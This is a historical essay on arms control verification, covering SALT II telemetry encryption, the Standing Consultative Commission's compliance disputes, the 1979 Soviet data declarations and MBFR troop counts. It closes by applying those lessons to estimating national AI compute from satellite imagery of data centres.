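SALT II, as published by the American Presidency Project, defined a heavy ICBM by its launch-weight and throw-weight, and limited the warheads on each type of missile to the most that a country had already tested on it. It also allowed each country to introduce only one new type of light ICBM, so the negotiators had to decide how much a missile could change before it counted as new. According to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, the American proposal set the line at a 5 percent change in size.

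In July 1978 the Soviet Union used a complex code to hide the data from warheads in tests over the Pacific, as Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reported. Secretary of State Vance raised this with Gromyko that December. Their compromise became a "common understanding" attached to Article XV(3) of SALT II. Each side could transmit its telemetry however it liked, including in code, but could not deliberately deny telemetry to the other "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance".

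### Rowny's objection

Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the American delegation and left in 1979 to oppose the treaty, thought this rule was worthless. In an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he called it a "Catch 22". The Americans had wanted no encryption at all. By his account, the Soviets promised not to encrypt anything the treaty's provisions covered, but then refused to put what the Americans wanted into those provisions.

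SALT II limited launch-weight, throw-weight and the number of warheads, and telemetry helped to check all three. But the treaty did not specify which telemetry channels had to stay readable. American officials who objected to an encrypted channel would have had to argue that it carried data they needed for verification, without being able to read it.

The Carter administration tried to settle what "impedes" meant by agreeing on an example with the Soviet Union. *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, dated 23 December 1978, reports that Vance told Gromyko the encryption in a test on 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko did not contradict him. An earlier cable, *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, reports Gromyko's assurance that the Soviet wording created a real obligation and that disputes about it could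 go to the SCC, the joint commission on compliance. The administration could therefore answer Rowny that the two sides had discussed a case that would break the rule and had a place to argue about others.

The weak part of this answer was Gromyko's silence. The earlier cable noted he had not expressly admitted that withholding telemetry could impede verification at all. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner on the SCC, warned senators the following September that Soviet silence never meant agreement. The Soviet Union encoded another SS-18 test in December 1978, while Vance and Gromyko were meeting. *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals*, a press report from the following month, noted that the Soviets had just accepted that such encoding would be prohibited. By the end of January the administration had warned Moscow about the encoding, according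 to *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979) in the New York Times.

Graybeal still preferred the vague wording. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a list of essential channels would have revealed American intelligence methods, and that general language left more room to challenge future Soviet actions. His fear of a "slippery slope" proved reasonable in the 1980s, when the Americans complained about encryption. Soviet delegates asked which data they needed, and the Americans would not say.

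Two months before the treaty was signed, Robinson described a capsule the Soviet Union was developing that recorded a missile's telemetry on tape and came down by parachute, so that the missile need not transmit anything. Robinson's sources thought the draft treaty did not specifically forbid this. General wording helped here too, because the final text mentions encryption only as an example of denying telemetry, and an American lawyer could argue that it also covered the capsule. The 1991 START treaty ended most of the argument by banning both encryption and capsules, with a few exceptions, and requiring each side to give the other its tapes.

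### What the United States lost in Iran

While the two governments were agreeing which signals had to stay readable, the United States lost its best place for receiving them, northern Iran. The CIA had two listening posts there, at Behshahr near the Caspian Sea and at Kabkan in the mountains near Mashhad. It gave up both during the Iranian revolution, the second in early 1979.

The posts were valuable because they were close to Tyuratam, the Soviet test range in Kazakhstan. These radio signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a receiver can pick up a missile only after it has risen above the horizon. That height is roughly the square of the distance divided by twice the Earth's radius, ignoring mountains and the missile's own movement. Kabkan was about 1,000 kilometres from Tyuratam, so a missile had to climb about 80 kilometres before the post could detect it. For a station in Turkey,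 2,000 kilometres away, the missile had to climb more than 300 kilometres, and its main engines might have stopped by then.

The Iranian posts could therefore record much of the powered flight, when analysts can estimate a missile's weight. At a meeting that Robinson covered, Daniel Graham, a retired general who opposed the treaty and had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the posts had watched Soviet tests around the clock. They also warned satellite operators to pay attention and gave aircraft in Alaska time to take off and observe the end of the flight.

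The administration planned to use U-2 aircraft with new antennas in the meantime, flying from Pakistan. Graham called the plan a fraud because a U-2 could not stay up all day or carry the tons of equipment the United States had kept in Iran. He had a political motive, but an unnamed official also told Robinson that the U-2's antennas were much less sensitive than ground antennas and that the crew would need to know about a test well in advance. Washington had also just cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear program, which made it uncertain whether the U-2s could use bases there.

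Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said in April 1979 that the United States needed about a year to recover enough capability to verify SALT II. Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, had reportedly told senators that replacing everything lost in Iran would take until 1984. The two estimates are compatible, because the Iranian posts had collected a good deal of intelligence that wasn't needed to verify SALT. The United States could still watch warheads come down near Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, so it had lost more of its ability to estimate missiles' weight than to count what they released. In the early 1980s, two stations in western China, operated by Chinese technicians, restored some of the lost coverage.

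### The commission in Geneva

When American analysts saw something that might violate an agreement, the United States could ask about it in the SCC. The two governments set up the commission in December 1972, and it first met in May 1973. Each side had a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Graybeal, the American commissioner, had spent 14 years studying foreign missiles at the CIA. His Soviet counterpart was a general, G. I. Ustinov.

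The treaty let the commissioners discuss both compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about something odd without accusing anyone. The American president decided which questions his side would raise. Graybeal's Soviet counterpart hinted that sensitive questions went to "the highest level", which Graybeal took to mean Brezhnev and the Politburo.

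A senior intelligence officer sat with the American delegation to make sure it did not reveal sources. The delegation could often describe what the Soviets had done without explaining how it knew. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he knew of no case in which secrecy had stopped the United States from raising or defending a complaint. If the country's security were at stake, it could always show the photographs, as it had during the Cuban missile crisis. He did not want to do that lightly, because he thought Soviet uncertainty about American intelligence was one of the best deterrents to cheating.

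The accused side could produce evidence more easily than the accuser. When the Soviets questioned whether the Americans had properly dismantled an unfinished missile-defence radar at Malmstrom, Montana, the American delegation showed them photographs of the site taken before and after the work. This exposed no intelligence source, since the Americans were photographing their own base, and it apparently settled the matter.

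The commission had no judge and took no votes. A case ended when the government that had raised it stopped pressing, so it could close without anyone deciding whether there had been a violation. That government could reopen the case if it saw something new. Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal, wrote that in every case the Americans raised, either the Soviets had stopped the practice or the Americans had learned enough to stop worrying.

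The Soviets also raised complaints, partly to balance the American ones, Buchheim and Graybeal thought. Several complaints from both sides ended in an explanation or a new rule.

| Complaint | Who raised it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| The SS-19 missile was much larger than existing "light" missiles | United States, 1975 | The SALT II negotiators took over the question and defined the limit |
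| A new missile-defence radar on Kamchatka, outside the test ranges the Americans had listed | United States, after October 1975 | The Soviets said a range already existed there; the two sides clarified the rule for new ones |
| 177 disused Atlas and Titan I launchers in the United States | Soviet Union, 1975 | The Americans described their condition; SALT II excluded them |
| A large radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | Soviet Union, 1975 | The Americans explained its purpose |

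Graybeal knew of only one clear violation, and the Soviets admitted it before the Americans brought it up. Under the Interim Agreement, they had to dismantle old launchers as new submarines went to sea, and procedures drawn up in the SCC gave them four months to finish. In early 1976 they were late in dismantling 41 launchers. They promised to finish by 1 June and to start no more sea trials until then. The State Department reported that they kept both promises, but the columnist Jack Anderson, citing intelligence findings, wrote that the work lasted until October.

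The same procedures had already made the Soviets give a figure for their own forces. In 1975 the CIA expected them to report six submarine launchers above the baseline of 740. They reported 23, and the CIA then found that the figure was correct. The excess was not a violation, because they had started dismantling 34 older launchers to compensate.

All this happened in private. The SCC's rules barred either commissioner from publishing its proceedings without the other's consent, and Buchheim thought this made the exchanges franker. The delegates could talk about "cheating", which the Soviets greatly resented in public. But Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that people at home were more likely to believe a specific accusation than a general assurance that the commission had dealt with it. Senator John Glenn worried that an administration that had spent so much effort selling SALT II would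 not want to report violations soon afterwards. Graybeal disagreed because he thought leaving a suspicion unraised would damage the treaty more than raising it.

### Silos for crews instead of missiles

In 1973 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building extra silos of an unfamiliar design at its missile fields. The Heritage Foundation put the number at about 150 and noted that their doors and suspension equipment were similar to those of missile silos. The Interim Agreement banned new ICBM launchers. If these silos held missiles, the Soviet Union would exceed its 1972 total of 1,618 launchers by about 9 percent.

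The Soviets replied that the silos were hardened launch-control centres, protected posts from which crews would fire the missiles in other silos. The two sides discussed the matter in 1975 and 1976 while the Americans collected more evidence. In early 1977 the United States accepted the explanation and closed the case, but said it would keep watching.

American satellites found the construction quickly, but it took nearly four more years to establish its purpose. Even the Heritage Foundation, which distrusted the Soviet record on SALT, thought it implausible that Moscow would risk installing 150 illegal missiles when it knew the Americans would notice. That was a good reason to doubt that the silos held illegal missiles, but it did not establish what was inside any particular silo.

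### An air-defence radar at a missile test

The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", and the United States had long worried about the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile. During 1973 and 1974, American observers saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles descending towards a missile-defence test range. The Soviets might have been collecting data for a missile defence, or using a convenient radar to measure their own missiles' flights.

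Graybeal ranked this as the most important of the eight American complaints from his time. The United States raised it in early 1975, at a special session of the SCC. The Soviets answered that they had tested no air-defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or measurement. The Americans had made the same exception in their own statement of April 1972. Graybeal admitted the statement "may have hurt us".

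The radar activity stopped a short time later. A private complaint often can't achieve more than this, but the halt did not show who was right. A government caught cheating would stop, but so might an innocent one that could easily use another radar and wanted to avoid a quarrel. The State Department said that if the tests were meant to upgrade the SA-5, they would have been only a first step, and that the Americans had seen none of the large changes to the rest of the system that would have had to follow. In 1978 the SCC agreed on a more precise definition of testing "in an ABM mode", so that the two sides would not have to rely on the American statement.

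### The covers over Minuteman silos

The Soviet complaint that Graybeal considered legitimate concerned shelters over American Minuteman silos. Since 1962, crews had put up shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to keep the weather off while they worked. In 1973 they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Four to twelve of these stood over silos at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

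The Soviets said that the shelters over American silos could be deliberate concealment, which the Interim Agreement prohibited. The Americans replied that the shelters only protected against the weather. They could also say that they had used shelters before 1972, but they could hardly claim that those had been as big. A Soviet analyst could not check the purpose of a roof from a satellite picture, and the Americans were using the shelters while modernising the silos, when he would most want to see them.

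In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, while insisting that it had never broken the agreement. The Soviets said they still could not see enough. They raised the issue again in the SALT II talks in November 1978, because the shelters made it harder to tell silos for the MIRVed Minuteman III from silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II. The Americans stopped using the shelters in May 1979, a month before the treaty was signed. The treaty bans shelters over ICBM silos if they impede verification, even if they are not meant to hide anything.

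The United States had made a similar complaint in 1977, when the Soviets put a large net over a silo they were converting at a test range. The Soviets answered that the agreement did not apply to the work, and later removed the net. In both cases the government stopped using the cover without admitting that it was illegal.

### How much detection was enough

American officials disagreed about how good monitoring had to be. The Carter administration's standard was "adequate" verification. It accepted that the Soviet Union might get away with small violations, but expected to discover any violation large enough to endanger the United States before the Soviets completed it. In a 1978 report, which the Heritage Foundation summarised, officials promised detection in time to respond.

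Monitoring is adequate if it detects a build-up early enough for the other side to respond before the balance is affected. For example, if the Soviet Union needed five years to build enough hidden missiles to affect the balance, and the United States needed three years to respond, monitoring would have to detect the build-up within two years. Twenty hidden missiles might never be detected, but they would change little when each side already had more than 2,200 missile launchers and bombers.

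Deciding what would affect the balance is the hard part. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that people who thought a small force was enough to deter an attack could tolerate more uncertainty than those who thought deterrence was fragile. Two officials could therefore agree about what satellites could detect and still disagree about whether a treaty was adequately verifiable.

The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification and pressed for inspectors on the ground. It also objected to violations of little military importance, because a government that got away with small ones might try larger ones. In January 1984 Reagan sent Congress a report accusing the Soviet Union of breaking several arms control commitments, including the SALT II rule on encryption. The treaty was not in force, but both governments had committed to observe that rule. Outside the government,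 the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* accused Moscow of encrypting missile tests and of jamming the satellites that watched them.

The new standard eventually resembled the old one. In 1988 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, told senators that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit. The means of verification changed more, because the INF Treaty allowed inspectors to visit Soviet missile sites. The Reagan administration was also less willing than Carter's to overlook a suspected violation, and the best example was a radar in Siberia.

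### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help direct missile defences. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across Siberia.

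The photographs were much more conclusive than in the earlier cases. A radar of this kind has a fixed face, so they showed both where it stood and which way it pointed. The Soviets told the SCC that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But it looked like their early-warning radars and faced a gap in their coverage through which American submarine-launched missiles could arrive from the Pacific.

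Reagan's report of January 1984 called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later the administration called it a violation without qualification. In September 1987 the Soviets let three American congressmen and their advisers walk around the unfinished buildings. The visitors doubted that the radar could direct missile defences, but its location was illegal even for an early-warning radar. The Soviets halted construction the next month. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Americans that his country would dismantle the radar, and in October he admitted to the Soviet parliament that it violated the treaty.

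By Carter's standard, the monitoring had worked. Construction of the radar was well advanced when the Americans found it, but it was still not operating six years later. The United States also detected the launch-control silos and the SA-5 tests well before they could have affected the balance. But these are only the cases that the United States noticed, so they cannot show how many it missed.

Enforcement was much less reliable. Fred Iklé, later director of the US arms control agency, had asked in a 1961 essay what a government would do after it detected a violation. Under SALT, neither government had a good option. The SCC could not order either side to act. The United States could build more weapons, refuse to sign the next agreement, or leave the ABM Treaty, but leaving would also free the Soviet Union to build defences. Reagan cited Soviet violations when he abandoned the SALT limits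 in 1986, but the Soviet Union did not then dismantle the radar.

Private complaints worked best when compliance required little sacrifice. The Soviets lost almost nothing by turning off an SA-5 radar or removing a net, and the Americans could manage without their shelters, especially when both sides wanted to finish SALT II. Giving up the Krasnoyarsk radar was harder because it meant abandoning an enormous building and admitting that years of official explanations were false. The Soviets did so only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and wanted better relations with the United States, which had made the radar an obstacle to further agreements.

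Shevardnadze told the parliament that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth about the station. The claim was convenient, since his government had defended the station for years, but it is believable given how little the Soviet military told the diplomats during SALT. Some of the officials who assured the Americans that the radar was for tracking satellites may not have known that this was false.

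## How the Soviet Union came to state its own numbers in 1979

On 18 June 1979, the day Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna, the heads of the two delegations, Ralph Earle and Viktor Karpov, signed a much shorter document listing the strategic weapons that each country had had on 1 November 1978. Each side also handed over a separate statement of the weapons it had on the day of signing. In the texts that the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces, the Soviet Union "declares" that it "possesses" certain numbers of launchers and bombers. Soviet negotiators had left such numbers to the Americans for most of a decade, but now they gave ten, four of which were zero.

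### How the Americans got the figures

SALT I did not require Soviet figures for land-based missiles, because under a freeze the Americans only had to watch for new silos. SALT II set equal totals for both sides, and the Soviet Union was above them. To work out how many weapons it had to scrap, the two governments first had to agree on how many it had.

In March 1977, early in Carter's presidency, Vance took two proposals to Moscow, one for deep cuts and one that put off the hardest questions. The Soviets rejected both, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the negotiations. By May the two sides had settled on a framework: a treaty lasting until 1985, a shorter-term protocol, and a set of principles for SALT III. The Americans then pressed for an "agreed data base", a list of each side's weapons that both accepted as correct.

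By 1978 Moscow had agreed to state its own numbers, according to Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator until that autumn. In a May 1979 interview with the journalist Pincus for the New York Review of Books, Warnke said that between 1972 and 1978 the Soviets had conceded every American demand on the "exchange of strategic data", launcher counting and interference with intelligence gathering. He was defending the treaty before a Senate vote, so he had reason to make the Soviet concessions sound large, but the memorandum itself confirms the concession on data.

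The Americans may not have had the Soviet figures when Warnke briefed senators on 29 November 1977. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's published transcript, Senator Frank Church asks him for the actual numbers. Warnke replies that "I think" the Soviets have about 2,500 delivery vehicles, which sounds like an American estimate.

Writers on SALT credit Vladimir Semenov, the Soviet chief negotiator before Karpov, with telling the Americans that they had overturned 400 years of Russian history by getting Moscow to state its numbers. The remark seems to survive only as an anecdote, with no first-hand record, so its wording is uncertain. According to the summary of Africa Commons' *Interview with Vladimir Semyonovich Semyonov, 1986* (1986), Semenov later said, more mildly, that he found the atmosphere of SALT I difficult because the two countries were directly addressing such important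 problems of their own security for the first time in history.

By 1978 the Soviet Union had little to lose militarily from the concession. The published transcript of Warnke's testimony, which came out that May, still contained the figure of 2,500, six months before the date the memorandum covers. The Americans already knew the total, and refusing to state it might have lost votes in the Senate, where several members had told Vance and Warnke how much they worried about verification. This account of Soviet motives is a guess, since neither the memorandum nor Warnke's interview explains them.

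### What the limits would have required

The documents list each category separately and give no overall total. Launchers with MIRVs are already included in the launcher figures, so the total is the sum of just three lines.

| | US, 1 Nov 1978 | USSR, 1 Nov 1978 | US, 18 June 1979 | USSR, 18 June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| – of these, MIRVed | 550 | 576 | 550 | 608 |
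| Submarine launchers | 656 | 950 | 656 | 950 |
| – of these, MIRVed | 496 | 128 | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 | 2,283 | 2,504 |

According to the November figures, the United States was 116 below the first limit of 2,400, and the Soviet Union was 104 above it. Both were above the second limit of 2,250, the United States by 34 and the Soviet Union by 254.

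The treaty had two limits partly because of Brezhnev. Warnke told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, in 1986 that Brezhnev had overruled his military advisers to accept equal ceilings at Vladivostok and wanted the Vladivostok numbers in the treaty. The Americans agreed to a first limit of 2,400, followed by a lower one, which Warnke called giving him the "cosmetics of Vladivostok".

Under the text published by the American Presidency Project, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap its first 104 weapons after the treaty took effect, with three months to scrap bombers, four for ICBM launchers and six for submarine launchers. During 1981 it would have had to scrap another 150, and the United States 34. Each side could choose which weapons to give up, and Time noted that Moscow could meet part of its obligation by scrapping ageing bombers and rockets.

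Vance had told the senators in November 1977 that the Soviets would have to dismantle about 300. The lower limit was not yet settled but was expected to be between 2,160 and 2,250, which meant a cut of 250 to 340 from a total of 2,500. The final cut was 254, near the low end of that range.

Senator John Glenn thought the choice between 2,400 and 2,250 was academic, because either number was enough to destroy both countries several times over. He would rather have argued about 500 or 550. Neither limit took effect, and the two sides never updated the figures, which they had promised to do when the treaty entered into force.

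### What a declaration adds to a count

Warnke estimated the Soviet total at about 2,500, and the Soviets said 2,504. The Americans worked to get the Soviets to state this figure even though their own estimate was already close, which may seem strange.

One reason is that an agreed starting figure makes later changes easy to track. The new total should equal the old one plus whatever a country has added, minus whatever it has scrapped. SALT II required the two sides to notify each other of dismantling at least twice a year in the Standing Consultative Commission, which was also to keep the data base up to date by category. The June statements show how this could have worked. In seven and a half months the Soviet Union had gained 32 MIRVed ICBM launchers and 16 MIRVed submarine launchers, but its total numbers of ICBM and submarine launchers had stayed the same, so it was replacing or converting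 launchers and not adding to them. American analysts could compare this with what they had seen at the missile fields and shipyards.

The 1972 figures allow a rougher check of the same kind. The Americans then estimated that the Soviets had about 1,618 ICBM launchers, 220 more than the Soviets declared for 1978. The Soviets had to trade in 209 old ICBM launchers to reach 950 submarine launchers, which explains all but 11 of the difference. Error in the original rough estimate could easily explain the rest.

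Agreeing on figures also forced the two sides to find out whether they were counting the same things. The American total is the best example. Warnke first told Church that the United States had a little under 2,100 delivery vehicles. Thomas Graham, his general counsel, corrected this to about 2,150, and Warnke explained that the number depended on how many B-52s one counted. A year later the memorandum gave 2,284. The United States had the same 1,710 missile launchers throughout, so the bombers account for the whole difference. The earlier total of 2,150 implies about 440 bombers, and the memorandum lists 574.

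Those 134 extra bombers changed what the treaty required. Warnke had agreed with Church that the United States would not have to destroy any of its missiles or bombers. That was true for a force of 2,150 weapons, even under the lowest limit then being discussed. But SALT II also counted weapons "in reserve, in storage, or mothballed", and on the memorandum's figures the United States was 34 over the limit. It could probably have complied by cutting up bombers it had already retired.

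The 177 disused Atlas and Titan I launchers that the Soviets had complained about mattered even more to the American total. The two governments excluded them in agreed statements, which the National Academies reprint. Counting them would have raised the total to 2,461, above even the first limit. The treaty also settled when a submarine under construction began to count, which had been in dispute in May 1972. Its launchers counted once it had begun sea trials, which satellites had some chance of seeing.

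A declaration also changes what a later discrepancy means. Suppose American satellites had found 1,410 Soviet ICBM silos in 1983. Without a declaration, the Soviets could have said that the Americans had always undercounted and had only now noticed the last few. After declaring 1,398, they could not have said this without admitting that their own figure was wrong. The Soviet Union would either have built 12 silos since 1979, which the treaty prohibited, or have made a false statement in 1979. It could still have claimed that the extra silos were of a kind the treaty did not count, such as test launchers or launch-control silos, but the Americans could have investigated that claim because it concerned specific silos.

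The close match between 2,500 and 2,504 is weaker evidence of Soviet honesty than it looks. Before they signed, the Soviets knew roughly what the Americans believed. If they had been hiding 60 missiles that no satellite had found, they could have left those out and still matched the American estimate. The test would have been harder if each side had written down its figures for Soviet forces before seeing the other's.

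### What the Soviet figures left out

The Soviet Union declared how many launchers it had but not where they were. A list of their locations would be much easier to prove false than a total.

Suppose satellites find 95 percent of ordinary silos, and the Soviet Union has 50 disguised silos on top of the 1,398 ordinary ones it declared. Each disguised silo has a 10 percent chance of being found. The Americans would expect to find about 1,328 ordinary silos and 5 disguised ones, or 1,333 in total. That is fewer than the Soviets declared, so the total gives no reason for suspicion. But if the Soviets had also declared the positions of the 1,398 silos, any disguised silo the Americans found would be missing from the list and would show that the declaration was false. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5 percent, if each discovery is independent of the others.

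The omission probably did little harm for silos, because the Americans had photographed the missile fields for years and had their own list. It mattered more for anything that moved or sat in a warehouse. The Soviets declared launchers, but gave no figure for the missiles they had built or the warheads on them. SALT II prohibited either side from keeping more ICBMs in its launcher areas than it needed for normal deployment, maintenance, training and replacement, but if a country declared neither its stocks nor its production, the other side had to guess what was normal.

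The declared numbers also followed the treaty's counting rules, so the 608 MIRVed ICBM launchers included every launcher at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, whatever missile it held. The Americans could work out a number like this themselves.

Brezhnev gave one production figure at the summit, for the Backfire, the bomber whose Russian name had been kept from Soviet diplomats. The Backfire was not among the 156 heavy bombers. On 16 June he handed Carter a written statement about the aircraft and confirmed that the Soviet Union would not build more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the agreement on the basis of the Soviet commitments. The figure was a ceiling on future production and did not reveal how many Backfires the Soviet Union already had.

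### Counting soldiers in central Europe

Three years before the SALT memorandum, the Soviet Union and its allies had already stated some of their own numbers in the talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR), and it had not helped. The talks, which were meant to cut the armies facing each other in central Europe, opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes twelve NATO and seven Warsaw Pact countries still meeting every week in a hall of the Habsburg palace seven years later.

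The CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* calls manpower the principal "currency" of the reductions, and NATO relied on an intelligence estimate of how many troops the other side had. In June 1976 the Warsaw Pact countries said they had about 805,000 ground troops in the area. NATO thought they had about 960,000. The gap of roughly 155,000 men was nearly a fifth of the declared figure.

A disagreement of that size made it impossible to agree on reductions. NATO wanted each alliance to come down to about 700,000 ground troops. The Warsaw Pact would have had to withdraw 105,000 troops by its own figures and 260,000 by NATO's. If the Pact had withdrawn 105,000 and announced that it had reached the ceiling, NATO would still have counted 855,000.

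Satellites could not settle the argument. A silo stays in one place for years and counts as one launcher however many people staff it, whereas soldiers move about, live indoors and go home when their service ends. Analysts can identify a division from its barracks and vehicles, but then have to assume how many men are in it. If they correctly find all 60 divisions but assume 13,000 men in each when the real average is 11,000, their total will be 120,000 too high.

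Even tanks were hard to count, although they are large and usually stand outdoors. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which produced joint estimates for the talks, raised their figure for Warsaw Pact tanks in the area from 15,500 to 16,000 in one revision, after finding more Soviet tanks in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. They planned to revise the figures every three months (CIA 1974).

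Differing definitions also made troop numbers hard to compare. One country may use soldiers to build roads or guard a border, while another uses civilians or police. Western sources disagreed about which side had more troops in Europe. In November 1988 NATO published estimates that put the Warsaw Pact ahead. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, had just put NATO ahead, by 2.34 million to 2.143 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*, NATO said that counting rules and definitions could explain such differences.

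Both sides had drawn up their 1979 list of missiles and bombers knowing that satellites could check most of it, but NATO did not believe the Warsaw Pact's troop figures. Better data might not have saved the troop talks, because the two alliances also wanted different things. Bluth, a scholar at the University of Leeds who used Eastern archives, found that the Warsaw Pact was trying to keep its own advantages while limiting West Germany's forces. The talks ended in February 1989 without an agreement.

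By then Soviet officials had changed their minds about publishing figures. In July 1988 the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that any figures they released had to be true, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988). He said the other side already knew the real figures to within tens of thousands of men and thousands of tanks, and would accuse them of lying before all mankind. This argument explains why a government might be honest about large numbers, but a lie smaller than the other side's margin of error would have been safe. The following January the Pact published detailed figures for its forces in Europe for the first time. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reported that they showed "rough parity" with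 NATO, which NATO's own estimates did not.

The INF Treaty of 1987 was the first to require a full and detailed exchange of data on the weapons it covered, according to *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT. It also let inspectors watch the missiles being destroyed. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1991 START treaty likewise combined detailed declarations with inspections.

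## What can be seen of an AI program without its owner's help

The United States could accept the Soviet figure of 1,398 ICBM launchers in 1979 because it had been counting silos by satellite for years. A government that wanted to limit a rival's AI program would also need its own count. The obvious thing to count is AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centres that house them.

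Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. A chip that does 2.5 times as many calculations per second as an H100 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

### Finding a data centre and watching it grow

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public catalogue of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or along the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. On 3 December 2026 the group estimated that its catalogue covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. The world total is also an estimate, based on chip sales.

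The search for a data centre often starts with a tip. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite pictures of the county, noticed freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that commercial pictures are poorly suited to finding data centres without a lead. An intelligence agency could search a whole country for them, as the CIA did for missile silos with CORONA, so it could probably find more than a private group.

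*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite pictures for data centres. The program recognised every data centre in its sample that could draw more than 10 megawatts (MW) and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, but acknowledge that the figure rests on this one analysis.

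Once analysts know where a site is, they can follow its construction closely, even in a country that publishes little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, China. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. On 11 June 2025, a satellite picture showed coloured smears over the cooling fans of the first AI building. The smears meant that the fans were turning, because a satellite camera records different colours a moment apart and a moving blade changes position in between. Vapour above the towers in March 2026 suggested that the building was still running. In May 2026, moving fans and parked cars indicated that a second building had opened, and a third followed in August. Epoch AI now estimates the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW.

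Satellites therefore had 20 months to detect the first building before it began operating. The same reasoning about the odds of detection that made the CIA confident it would find missile complexes applies here, at least for a site of this size.

Pictures can also show that a company's announcement is wrong. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, reported that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. A picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The Federation's study found the steelwork only nearing completion in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In January 2026 Colossus 2, the Memphis cluster of Elon Musk's AI company, was announced as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite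 images showed only 350 MW of cooling. Colossus 2 has since grown past a gigawatt, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known AI data centre, at 1,246 MW.

Both companies had exaggerated, as businesses seeking customers and investors have reason to do. A government breaking an agreement would instead want its program to look smaller than it is. These cases show that imagery can expose a false claim about a known site, which is easier than finding a hidden one.

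### Power, cooling and heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an analyst can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans, measures the fans, and uses manufacturers' specifications to work out how much heat they can remove. For a building at Google's site in Omaha, Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity.

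Epoch AI has been able to compare its estimates with the true cooling capacity in only two cases. Where it had some other reference figure, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But the group had adjusted its model to fit the reference data, so this range overstates the method's accuracy. A further analysis suggests that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the estimate of 170 MW at Horinger, that means a range of 121 to 238 MW, with a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

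The analysts can also misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such data centre can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

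In the United States, paperwork helps narrow estimates of a data center's power. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. For the first Colossus site in Memphis, estimates based on the cooling equipment alone ranged from 200 to 500 MW, but the local utility had announced that the site would receive 300 MW.

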